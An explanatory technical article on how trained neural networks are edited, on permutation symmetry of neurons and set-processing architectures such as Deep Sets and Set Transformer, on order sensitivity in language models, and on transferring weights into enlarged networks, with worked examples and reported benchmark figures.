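# Set-processing neural networks and the editing of trained models

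## Trained networks, edits and the order of neurons

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. If a trained network does something wrong or lacks something useful, its developers can train it again from the start, which is expensive, or change its existing weights. An edit is a deliberate change to a trained network's weights, meant to alter a stated behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. Set-processing networks, which come from a different line of work, take unordered collections as input, such as the points in a three-dimensional scan. The two subjects share some mathematics because the units inside a network have no natural order either.

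### A network with two hidden neurons

The formula y = 3 relu(x) − relu(2x + 1), where relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, is a small but complete neural network. It has two hidden neurons between the input x and the output y. Neuron A multiplies x by 1, adds 0 and applies relu. Neuron B multiplies x by 2, adds 1 and applies relu. The output is three times A's result minus B's result. Each neuron has an incoming weight, a bias (the number it adds) and an outgoing weight, which are (1, 0, 3) for A and (2, 1, −1) for B. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer. Larger networks stack many layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

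Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. Suppose the network should output 1 at x = 1 but outputs 3 − 3 = 0. The squared error, a simple choice of loss, is 1. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. With a step of 0.01 times the gradient, A becomes (1.06, 0.06, 3.02) and B becomes (1.98, 0.98, −0.94). The output at x = 1 rises from 0 to 0.60, and a few more steps would bring it close to 1.

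The step also changes the output at x = 2 from 1 to 1.94, although this was not part of the intended edit. The output at x = −1 stays the same because both neurons give 0 there before and after the step. As in this example, editing is difficult largely because the weights that produce one answer also produce others.

### The parts of a transformer that people edit

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one running vector per token through all its layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write one layer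 as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this point central to the study of these models. An edit to one block directly changes that block's term in the sum, and it also changes later terms because later blocks take the altered stream as input.

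Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has several heads, and each head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head moves to the first. A fourth matrix turns the result into a vector that the head adds to the stream.

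The MLP block works on each token separately, and in its classic form it has two matrices:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as relu, applied to each number separately. Apart from the extra output bias b₂, this is the small network from above with vectors in place of single numbers. Row j of W₁ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron j, and column j of W₂ holds its outgoing weights, so the block's output is a sum with one term per neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. Many newer models use a gated variant with a third matrix, but *Weight Patching* (2026) shows that each neuron there still adds its own term to the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention routes information and MLP blocks often retrieve facts. Many methods for editing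 facts therefore change only W₂, in one or a few layers.

The simplest way to change a trained model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. It takes a lot of computation and can erase earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA instead. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B and A with width 8 together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. If the width is 1, BA is a rank-one update, the product of one column and one row. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, report that LoRA matches or beats full fine-tuning on many tasks, though combining several LoRA adapters cleanly remains hard. Subtracting the old weights from the fine-tuned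 ones gives a task vector, which people can add to other models.

### Four measures of an edit

In *Editable Neural Networks*, an early formal account of editing, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) treat an editor as a function that takes the current weights and a constraint, such as "this image must get that label", and returns new weights that satisfy it. Their simplest editor repeats gradient steps until the constraint holds. They tried it on an image classifier with a 6.3% error rate, making 1,000 separate edits that each assigned a random label to one test image. Plain gradient descent succeeded within ten steps 98.8% of the time, but an average edit shifted the error rate over the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points, which is large relative to 6.3%. The size of the shift depended a good deal on how they made the edit. It was 1.77 points when they used a different step rule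 (RMSProp) and allowed only one part of the network to change, and 0.86 when they also trained the classifier in advance to tolerate edits.

Later work on language models has settled on roughly four measures, under varying names:

- Success on the request is the share of requests for which the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt in the request. Papers usually call it reliability.
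- Generalisation is the share of related prompts on which the change also holds. The usual test rewords the request. A stricter one, which *SAKE* (2025) calls portability, asks about other knowledge that the edit ought to affect: a model that has learned of a company's move to Oslo should also name Norway as its country.
- Side effects are changes in behaviour that the edit was not meant to cause. Papers usually report the reverse, locality, the share of unrelated prompts on which the model answers as it did before. Locality rewards sameness, so a model that keeps a wrong answer scores as well as one that keeps a right answer.
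- General ability kept is the score on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with the score before the edit.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) show in *KLOD* why all four are needed. They made 3,000 factual changes to Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model, by fine-tuning a single MLP output matrix. They compared their own method, KLOD, with LocFT-BF, an existing fine-tuning recipe, on two standard collections of requests. All figures are percentages.

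| Requests | Model | Success | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | before editing | 0.87 | 1.18 | 100 | 62.11 |
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| CounterFact | KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| ZsRE | before editing | 26.00 | 25.26 | 100 | 62.11 |
| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.93 | 89.21 | 51.24 | 62.10 |
| ZsRE | KLOD | 99.89 | 86.85 | 86.47 | 61.42 |

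On CounterFact, LocFT-BF made almost every requested edit but also changed almost everything it should have left alone. The ZsRE results are in a way more worrying, because locality fell by about half while general ability changed by a hundredth of a point. Anyone who checked only the broad tests would have seen no damage. Averaging the four scores doesn't reveal the damage either, since the LocFT-BF model averages 49.85 on CounterFact, above the unedited model's 41.04.

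Jeong and colleagues attribute the damage to the usual training loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when that answer is already very likely, and does not limit how the probabilities of other tokens shift. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it passes a set threshold, 0.85 in these runs, and penalises shifts among the other tokens. Locality improved greatly, with some loss of generalisation on CounterFact, but a score of 44.75 still means that more than half of the unrelated answers changed. The success figures are probably inflated too, because the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one, which is easier than answering freely.

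### Prompts, filters and steering vectors

People can change what a model does without editing its weights. A prompt changes the input. A filter blocks certain inputs or outputs. An operator can also add a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs, for example to make its answers less flattering.

None of these is an edit in the sense above, though steering is closer to one than it looks. If a layer computes Wh + b, adding a fixed vector v to the result gives Wh + (b + v), which is the same as changing the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds on this to place the methods in one scheme, in which local fine-tuning changes W and b, LoRA changes W through its thin matrices, and steering changes only b. The practical difference is that an operator can apply a steering vector to one conversation and drop it for the next, whereas Ostermann and colleagues count fine-tuning as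 hard to reverse, although anyone who has kept the old weights can restore them.

Prompting is easy and, as Barez and colleagues note, often works better than methods that modify the model's internals. The case for editing is strongest where the developer does not control how the model runs. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the filter and the system prompt, but an edit is part of the weights, although further training might remove it.

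### Reordering neurons without changing the function

Two definitions describe how a function responds to a change of order. Let X be a list of n items and P an operation that reorders a list. Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *On permutation-invariant neural networks*, survey architectures built around both properties, which in this notation are:

f(PX) = f(X) (permutation invariant)

f(PX) = P f(X) (permutation equivariant)

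The sum of 2, 5 and 9 is 16 in any order, so summing is invariant. Deep Sets, the best-known network for sets, relies on this fact. Subtracting the largest number from each item turns (2, 5, 9) into (−7, −4, 0) and (9, 2, 5) into (0, −7, −4). Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, so this operation is equivariant.

Swapping the small network's two neurons, each with its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, changes the list of weights from (1, 0, 3, 2, 1, −1) to (2, 1, −1, 1, 0, 3). The formula changes from 3 relu(x) − relu(2x + 1) to −relu(2x + 1) + 3 relu(x), which is the same sum in a different order, so y is the same for every x. The whole neuron has to move, however. If only the incoming weights and biases are swapped, the network becomes 3 relu(2x + 1) − relu(x), and its output at x = 1 changes from 0 to 8.

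The same holds for a layer of any width. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the argument in matrix form. Without biases, a network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x). Reordering the hidden neurons replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is now the matrix that does the reordering and Pᵀ undoes it. Because σ acts on each number separately, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), so σ is equivariant. The new network computes W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x), which equals the original W₂σ(W₁x) because PᵀP is the identity.

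A layer of n distinct neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 such orderings, all giving the same function. That is 2 orderings for two neurons, 3,628,800 for ten, and a number with more than 60,000 digits for 16,384. With several hidden layers, the counts multiply, as *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) sets out.

Other changes besides reordering also leave a network's function the same. With relu, one can double a neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, since −½ relu(4x + 2) equals −relu(2x + 1). Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many more cases, including swapping attention heads along with all their matrices. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) points out that sparse wiring or a linear residual connection can tie hidden units to fixed positions. In a transformer,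 one can freely reorder the neurons inside one MLP block, but reordering the dimensions of the residual stream requires the same change in every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it.

A hidden layer is in effect a set of neurons, stored in an arbitrary order that results from training. A metanetwork, which is a network that takes another network's weights as input, should therefore give the same output for all n! orderings of a layer's n neurons, and any edit it proposes should be reordered along with the neurons. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes architectures that meet these requirements with layers inspired by Deep Sets. The same issue arises when weights are copied from one network to a changed version of it. Each weight belongs to a particular input, and losing track of that pairing scrambles the function, as the half-finished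 swap did. A batch of edits is also a set. Jeong and colleagues train on their 3,000 requests together, shuffled, over several passes, so the order in which the requests were written has no special meaning. When a method applies requests one at a time, their order can matter, because each edit starts from weights that the previous ones have changed.

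## How a network can process an unordered set

An ordinary layer has separate weights for each input position, so it accepts only lists of a fixed length, and shuffling a list usually changes the output. A network for sets has to accept any number of elements and give the same output whatever their order. Training an ordinary network on shuffled copies of its data makes it less sensitive to order but does not guarantee that order has no effect. Averaging its outputs over every possible order does guarantee this, but requires n! runs for n elements. Most set architectures provide the same guarantee with much less computation by processing the elements singly or in pairs and combining the results with an operation, such as addition, that does not depend on order.

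### Encode, add, decode

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed the simplest design of this kind:

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)), where the sum runs over all elements x of the set X

The encoder φ is a network that turns each element into a vector of fixed length, using the same weights for every element. The model adds these vectors coordinate by coordinate, and a second network, the decoder ρ, turns the sum into the output. Gradient descent trains both networks together.

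Let X be {1, 2, 4} and φ(x) = (1, x, x²). The three encodings are (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 4, 16), and they add up to (3, 7, 21) in any order. A decoder can use this total to compute the mean, 7/3, and the variance, 21/3 − (7/3)² = 14/9. If X had a fourth element, the total would change but would still have three entries, so the same decoder would work.

Any function of this form ignores order. Zaheer and colleagues prove that, in two cases, every function that ignores order can also be written in this form. One is the countable case, where the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the words in a dictionary. The encoder turns element number c into 4⁻ᶜ. The encodings of elements 1, 2 and 4 sum to 0.1101 in base 4, and the digits show exactly which elements are present. A decoder can look up the right output for each sum, so a single number is enough to compute any function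 of the set.

No real network could use this code. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sets of small greyscale images. There are so many possible images that even meaningful ones must be assigned enormous numbers, and including one changes the total by far too little for any computer to register. Repeated elements also break the code. For example, four copies of element 2 give 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, the same as one copy of element 1.

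The continuous case is more useful. It covers continuous functions of a fixed number n of real numbers from a bounded range, and the encoder is φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, xⁿ). For {1, 2, 4} this adds the sum of the cubes, 73, to the earlier total. The Newton–Girard formulas, which are classical algebra, turn such sums of powers into the coefficients of the polynomial that has the elements as its roots:

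7

(7² − 21)/2 = 14

(7³ − 3 × 7 × 21 + 2 × 73)/6 = 8

The polynomial is t³ − 7t² + 14t − 8, which factors as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 4). The total therefore determines the whole set, and a decoder can in principle recover the elements and apply any function to them. This decoder is continuous because a small change in the coefficients moves the roots only a little. Continuity matters because networks with the usual activation functions compute only continuous functions.

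The theorem shows that a suitable encoder and decoder exist, not that training will find them. Zaheer and colleagues tested this with 100,000 training sets of up to ten images of handwritten digits, each set labeled only with the sum of its digits. They then tested the trained networks on sets of up to 50 images. Deep Sets did much better on the longer sets than recurrent networks of similar size, which process the images as a sequence. It still got about 40% of the 50-image sets wrong. That is roughly the expected rate, since the best classifiers misread about 1% of these images, and the chance of misreading at least one in 50 is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The task suits the architecture unusually well because the right answer is itself a sum.

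### One output per element

Some tasks need an answer for each element, and for these the layers should be equivariant. Suppose a layer multiplies a list x of n numbers by an n by n matrix Θ and then applies a nonlinear function to each result. Equivariance requires ΘPx = PΘx for every list x and every reordering P, which means that Θ = PΘPᵀ. (This assumes that the nonlinear function never gives two inputs the same output, as is true of the sigmoid.)

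Replacing Θ with PΘPᵀ moves the entry in row i and column j to the row and column that P assigns to i and j. For the matrix to stay the same under all reorderings, each entry has to equal every entry whose place it can take. An entry on the diagonal can reach any other place on the diagonal, but never leaves it. An entry off the diagonal can reach any other place off it. So only two values are free:

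Θ = λI + γ11ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones. The layer multiplies each element by λ and adds γ times the sum of the whole set. With λ = 3 and γ = −1, the list (1, 2, 4) becomes (−4, −1, 5), and (4, 1, 2) becomes (5, −4, −1). The layer has two weights regardless of the list's length, while an ordinary layer has n² for a list of n elements. If the elements are vectors, λ and γ become matrices. The same argument, applied to the rows and columns of weight matrices, gives layers that act on another network's weights.

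A stack of such layers is still equivariant, and pooling at the end makes the whole network invariant. Zaheer and colleagues tested three of these layers on sets of 16 photographs, in which 15 faces shared two attributes that the other lacked. After training on 18,000 sets without access to the attributes, the network found the odd face in 75% of test sets. A baseline that pooled the set and then used ordinary layers scored about 6.3%, or one in sixteen. Pooling discards which position each face came from, so the baseline could only guess, and the comparison is weaker evidence than the gap suggests.

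### What each kind of pooling loses

PointNet, a 2017 network by Qi and colleagues for three-dimensional scans, takes the maximum in each coordinate instead of the sum. Kimura and colleagues write it as f(X) = ρ(max φ(x)). OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, pooled similarly over the units in play. Averaging is another common choice, and all of these operations lose some information about the set.

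The mean of the encoded elements is the same for {1, 2} and {1, 1, 2, 2}, whatever the encoder, because both contain 1 and 2 in the same proportions. A network that uses the mean to count objects therefore needs the size of the set as a separate input. This insensitivity to set size is an advantage when the task is to estimate a property of a population from samples of different sizes.

Pooling by maximum gives the same result for {1, 2} and {1, 2, 2}. If the encoding has K coordinates, at most K elements determine the result, and deleting any of the others doesn't change it. Pooling by maximum therefore can't add up digits, but it suits scans, where most points are redundant. Zaheer and colleagues used a version of Deep Sets that pools by maximum to classify objects into 40 classes. Its accuracy was 90% with 5,000 points per object and 82% with 100.

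A sum can separate both of those pairs with the right encoder, but common encoders give some different collections the same total. A relu network is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments. For almost any number a, φ(a − ε) + φ(a + ε) = 2φ(a) when ε is small enough, so {a − ε, a + ε} and {a, a} have the same total. *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling* (2025) proves that sums of piecewise-linear encodings cannot separate all collections in general, even if the encoder takes several elements at a time. They can if the elements come from a bounded range and keep some minimum distance from each other. Sums also grow with the number of elements, so a decoder trained on small sets gets unfamiliar inputs from large ones.

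Kimura and colleagues note that the behaviour of Deep Sets depends a good deal on the pooling method, and they propose a family of power means that covers several such methods. A power mean raises the elements to the power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. For {1, 2, 4}, it gives 2.33 with p = 1 (the ordinary mean), 2.65 with p = 2 and 3.58 with p = 10. As p grows, it approaches the maximum, 4.

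### How long the summed vector must be

The proof for continuous functions uses n + 1 coordinates for n numbers. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that n coordinates are enough to represent every continuous function of up to n real numbers, and that some functions cannot be represented with fewer.

The maximum cannot be represented exactly in this way if φ is continuous and outputs fewer than n numbers. Suppose some φ and ρ did give the exact maximum of every set of up to n numbers. Applying ρ to the total of a set's encodings would give the largest element. Subtracting that element's encoding and applying ρ again would give the next largest, and so on until none were left. The total would then determine all n elements. But no continuous function can map n independent real numbers to fewer than n without giving two different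 inputs the same value. For example, the first coordinate of the encoding (1, x, x²) only counts the elements, which leaves two coordinates for three numbers. As a result, {2 − √2, 3, 2 + √2} and {1, 2, 4} have the same total, (3, 7, 21), although their largest elements are about 3.41 and 4.

Exact representation is a demanding requirement, however, and a network can closely approximate the maximum with only one coordinate. It encodes each element x as e^(ax), adds the results, takes the logarithm and divides by a. For {1, 2, 4} this gives 4.17 with a = 1 and 4.00001 with a = 5. In their 2021 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues therefore constructed a function that is hard even to approximate. It sorts the elements and takes the largest minus the second largest plus the third largest, and so on. For three numbers between −1 and 1, the result is also between −1 and 1. A Deep Sets network with fewer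 than three coordinates has a worst-case error of at least 1 on these inputs, no better than a network that always outputs 0. A network that sorts its inputs first needs only one linear layer to compute the same function.

Typical tasks are less demanding. In the 2019 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to output the median of a set, varying the size of the set and the number of coordinates, with 500 runs per setting. The error fell as they added coordinates and then levelled off. The number of coordinates at which it levelled off grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set, but stayed below that size. The networks had learned to estimate the median for the kinds of data in training, which takes less information than computing it for every possible input.

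All this concerns sets of single numbers, but points in a scan have three coordinates, and a hidden neuron in a large model has thousands of weights. Encoding each coordinate separately by its powers fails here. The sets {(1, 10), (2, 20)} and {(1, 20), (2, 10)} give the same totals, because the totals don't record which first coordinate belongs with which second coordinate. Earlier constructions, such as one by Segol and Lipman, solved this with products of powers of all the coordinates, but the number of products grows very quickly as sets and elements get larger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, avoid this growth by combining each element's coordinates in many different ways and applying an exponential to every combination. They prove that n⁴d² summed coordinates are enough for n elements of d coordinates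 each, but leave open how complicated the decoder has to be.

*Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) cites a much smaller sufficient number, 2nd + 1, from work by Dym and Gortler. It also proves that at least d(n − 1) coordinates are necessary, even if the network outputs a single number. For elements with more than one coordinate, the minimum is therefore known to within a factor of a little over two, except for very small sets.

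| Result | Formula | 100 elements, 3 coordinates each | 100 elements, 100 coordinates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient (Segol and Lipman) | number of products of powers | 176,850 | about 9 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Sufficient (Wang and colleagues) | n⁴d² | 900 million | 10¹² |
| Sufficient (Dym and Gortler) | 2nd + 1 | 601 | 20,001 |
| Necessary (Sved and colleagues) | d(n − 1) | 297 | 9,900 |

The lower bound is a problem for networks that take other networks as input. Consider an MLP block with 16,384 hidden neurons, each with 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights. The block has 134,217,728 weights, and the bound d(n − 1) is 134,209,536. A summed vector that could support every continuous function of the block would therefore have to be about as long as the full list of its weights. A practical network of this kind can work only if the function it is learning is much simpler than the worst case.

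The encoder can also take several elements at once, with the sum running over all pairs or triples. This general scheme is called Janossy pooling. If the encoder takes all n elements together, one coordinate is enough because the encoder can compute the answer by itself, but the sum then has at least n! terms. For pairs, Sved and colleagues prove the first lower bound on the number of coordinates that grows with the size of the set. The bound is weak. For 100 points in three dimensions, it is 9 coordinates, while the smallest number known to suffice is still the 601 from Deep Sets.

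### Attention over a set

Attention closely resembles Janossy pooling over pairs. The output for each element is a mean of all the values, weighted by how well the element's query matches each value's key. The calculation doesn't use the elements' positions, so the operation is equivariant.

Attention is useful because it lets the network compare elements directly. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging a set of ingredients, where an encoder that takes one ingredient at a time can't detect that garlic and vanilla clash. A Deep Sets decoder could learn to detect the clash from the sum of the encodings, but attention has comparison built in.

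*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds a complete set architecture from attention. Comparing all n elements with each other takes n² comparisons, which is 25 million per attention head for a scan of 5,000 points. To reduce this, the architecture adds m learned vectors called inducing points. The inducing points first attend to the set, which takes mn comparisons and produces m summary vectors. The elements then attend to the summaries, which takes another mn comparisons. With m = 32, the total for the scan is 320,000 per head. The output still has one vector per element and is still equivariant, but all information passed between elements has to go through the 32 summary vectors.

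The Set Transformer also pools by attention. A learned seed vector serves as the query, and the output is the weighted mean of the elements for that query, at a cost of n comparisons per seed. Several seeds give several outputs, for instance one for each cluster in the data. In the simplest case, where elements are single numbers and the weight of x is proportional to e^(ax), the pooled value is

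Σ x e^(ax) / Σ e^(ax)

A network can summarize a set of numbers with the weighted mean Σx·e^(ax) / Σe^(ax), where a is learned. For {1, 2, 4}, this is 2.33 with a = 0, 3.65 with a = 1 and 3.9999 with a = 5, so adjusting a during training can move the result anywhere between the mean and the maximum. The numerator and denominator are both sums with one term per element, which makes this a Deep Sets network with two coordinates. Zaheer and colleagues list it as a way to approximate the maximum. Because the result is a weighted mean, it can't distinguish {1, 2} from {1, 1, 2, 2}.

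Lee and colleagues trained several networks to output the largest number in a set. The mean absolute error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 1.90 with sum pooling, 0.14 with max pooling and 0.21 with their attention architecture. A network with sum pooling can approximate the maximum to any accuracy, so its poor result comes from training and not from a limit on what the architecture can represent. The attention architecture came close to max pooling without anyone having to choose an operation suited to the task in advance.

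On harder tasks the advantage of attention is less consistent. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) trained networks to imitate voting rules. This is a natural test because the result of an anonymous election should not depend on the order of the ballots. They generated elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 candidates (3 to 10 for the Kemeny rule, which takes a lot of computation) and used networks with about 10 million weights each. Plurality counts first choices and Borda awards points by rank, while the other three rules compare candidates head to head. The figures are the share of elections in which the network picked the right winner.

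| Network | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Graph network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Deep Sets | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary MLP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The Set Transformer is clearly ahead only on Kemeny, and it is slightly behind Deep Sets on Copeland. One likely reason is that none of these rules requires comparing voters with each other. The winner depends only on totals over the voters, such as how many prefer one candidate to another, which a sum can represent exactly. The ordinary MLP also does surprisingly well, and most of the gaps are small.

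Researchers still use the Set Transformer's blocks. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), for example, uses them for statistical inference on graphs.

### Why a language model's answer depends on order

A transformer without position information is equivariant, because attention is equivariant and the MLP blocks process each token separately. It would give the word "dog" the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Language models therefore include position information, either by encoding each token's position or by making the match between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Most also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the model generates text from left to right.

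A model can still use the order of its input after the position information is removed. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that the causal mask alone lets a model reconstruct that order. For example, if an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the first token gets weight 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/3 at position 3, so its weight reveals the current position.

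Sensitivity to order is a problem when part of a prompt is really a set, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or the documents returned by a search. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but got it wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped. Such inconsistencies affected a few percent of the questions, and some remained when the questions were written as Python code. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, with eight random orders of the material in each prompt, and the results varied with the order for a large share of the questions.

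Egressy and Stühmer measured the effect on multiple-choice tests by trying the possible orders of the options. Gemma 2B, a small Google model that they had fine-tuned for the task, averaged 55.2% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. It answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in all 24 orders, which is a strict test. Guessing one option per question and keeping it in every order would score 25%. Across five models and four tests, the gap between average accuracy and accuracy in every order ranged from 3.4 to 31.7 percentage points. The models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in the strongest current systems.

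Language models that judge other models' answers are also sensitive to order, and may favour whichever answer comes first regardless of its quality. Such judges are now commonly used to evaluate systems and to produce training data.

### Removing the order of the options

A brute-force way to remove a model's sensitivity to the order of the options is to run it on every order and take a majority vote, which requires 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. *Towards Order Fairness* instead trains the model to be less sensitive to order, without guaranteeing order-independence. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, 2024) guarantees order-independence for models that are already trained, by changing how the input represents the parts whose order should not matter.

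In Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer change the model's position numbers and its attention mask, then fine-tune it with LoRA. All the options start from the same position number. If the question ends at position 5, every option begins at position 6, so the words within an option keep their order but the options have no order among themselves. The new mask lets prompt tokens draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, except that tokens in different options cannot draw on each other.

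Without that exception, the model could mix up the contents of the options. Suppose Paris is great and London is awful in one prompt, and the reverse is true in another. Both prompts contain the same words at the same position numbers, so the model couldn't tell which adjective belongs to which city. The same pairing problem arises when a set network encodes each coordinate separately.

The results for Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge show the effect of each change. All figures are percentages, and in every case the model was fine-tuned on the ARC-Challenge training questions.

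| Version of the model | Average over orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions and causal mask | 55.20 | 23.72 |
| No positions, causal mask | 35.70 | 14.76 |
| No positions, no causal mask | 32.08 | 32.08 |
| Shared option positions, no causal mask | 51.28 | 51.28 |
| Shared option positions and separated options (Set-LLM) | 57.76 | 57.76 |
| Set-LLM with extra training | 65.02 | 65.02 |

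Removing the positions but keeping the causal mask left a gap of 21 points between the two scores, as expected if the mask reveals order. Removing both closed the gap but also removed the word order within each sentence, and accuracy fell to 32%. The extra training used about 10,000 instruction-following examples to help the model adjust to its new input format. An ordinary Gemma 2B with the same extra training reached about 60% by majority vote over 24 runs, and Set-LLM did better with a single run.

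Across all five models and four tests, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in all 20 cases with the worst possible order and in 18 of 20 with a random order. It beat the majority vote in 16 of 20. Invariance thus takes little compute to run and did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it requires fine-tuning, and Egressy and Stühmer tested it only on multiple-choice questions. An invariant model also repeats its mistakes in every order, so a model with 65% accuracy still gets the other 35% of questions wrong however the options are arranged.

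Even a network proven to be invariant can give slightly different outputs when its inputs are reordered, because computers round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. In a deep network, such differences build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but tested them with 32-bit numbers. They found no inconsistencies at the higher precision, though inference was slower.

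## Carrying trained weights into a changed network

Developers often want to change a network after training it, for example by adding an input or widening a layer. This changes the shape of some weight matrices, so the old weights no longer fit. To avoid retraining from scratch, developers usually initialize the new network to compute the same function as the old one, then continue training.

### Growing a network without changing its output

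The two-neuron network y = 3 relu(x) − relu(2x + 1) can gain a second input, u, without changing its output if both neurons start with a weight of 0 on u. Training can then change these weights. For example, the network outputs 0 at x = 1 and u = 2. If the target is 1, a gradient step of the same size as before (0.01) moves neuron A's weight on u to 0.12 and neuron B's to −0.04, so the network begins to use the new input.

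*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) widens a layer by copying a neuron with its incoming weights and giving each copy half the original outgoing weight. Neuron B, which was (2, 1, −1), becomes two neurons, each with weights (2, 1, −½). At x = 1 the output is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, as before, and it is also unchanged at every other x.

However, exact copies also get the same gradient. After one step towards the target of 1 at x = 1, both copies are (1.99, 0.99, −0.44). They stay identical, so the wider layer can do nothing the old one couldn't. *μpscaling small models* (2026) proves that, with suitably rescaled learning rates, a network widened this way follows exactly the same training path as the original. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, unless the training method already treats them differently, as dropout does by switching off neurons at random. With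 this noise, the new network matches the old one only approximately.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by giving new neurons random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. A new neuron with weights (0.7, −0.2, 0) leaves the output unchanged. At x = 1 its value is 0.5, so the same gradient step moves its outgoing weight to 0.01, and from the next step its incoming weights can also change. If all three weights started at zero, every gradient would be zero and the neuron would never learn.

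Chen and colleagues also add whole layers, which start as the identity and so pass their input on unchanged. This works with relu because relu(relu(z)) = relu(z), but not with the sigmoid. To test widening, they started an image classifier from a trained network with about 30% as many parameters in most layers. It reached the same final accuracy as a classifier started from random weights, but after about 3 million batches of images rather than about 5 million.

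### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a network that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. It had about 159 million parameters by the end of training, and five copies of it each controlled one of the five characters, or heroes, on a team. OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019, when it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

During those ten months, the developers kept adding inputs and actions, and the game's publisher released new versions with different rules. Berner and colleagues use the term "surgery" for transferring trained weights across such a change. Most surgeries added inputs, and the developers set the weights on the new inputs to zero.

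Other changes had no exact solution. In August 2018 the team doubled the network's main layer, an LSTM, from 2,048 to 4,096 units. An LSTM feeds its own state back into itself at each step, so random new weights would disturb the old units. Setting the new weights to zero would leave the new units identical to each other. The team used small random weights, made as large as possible without noticeably reducing the player's skill.

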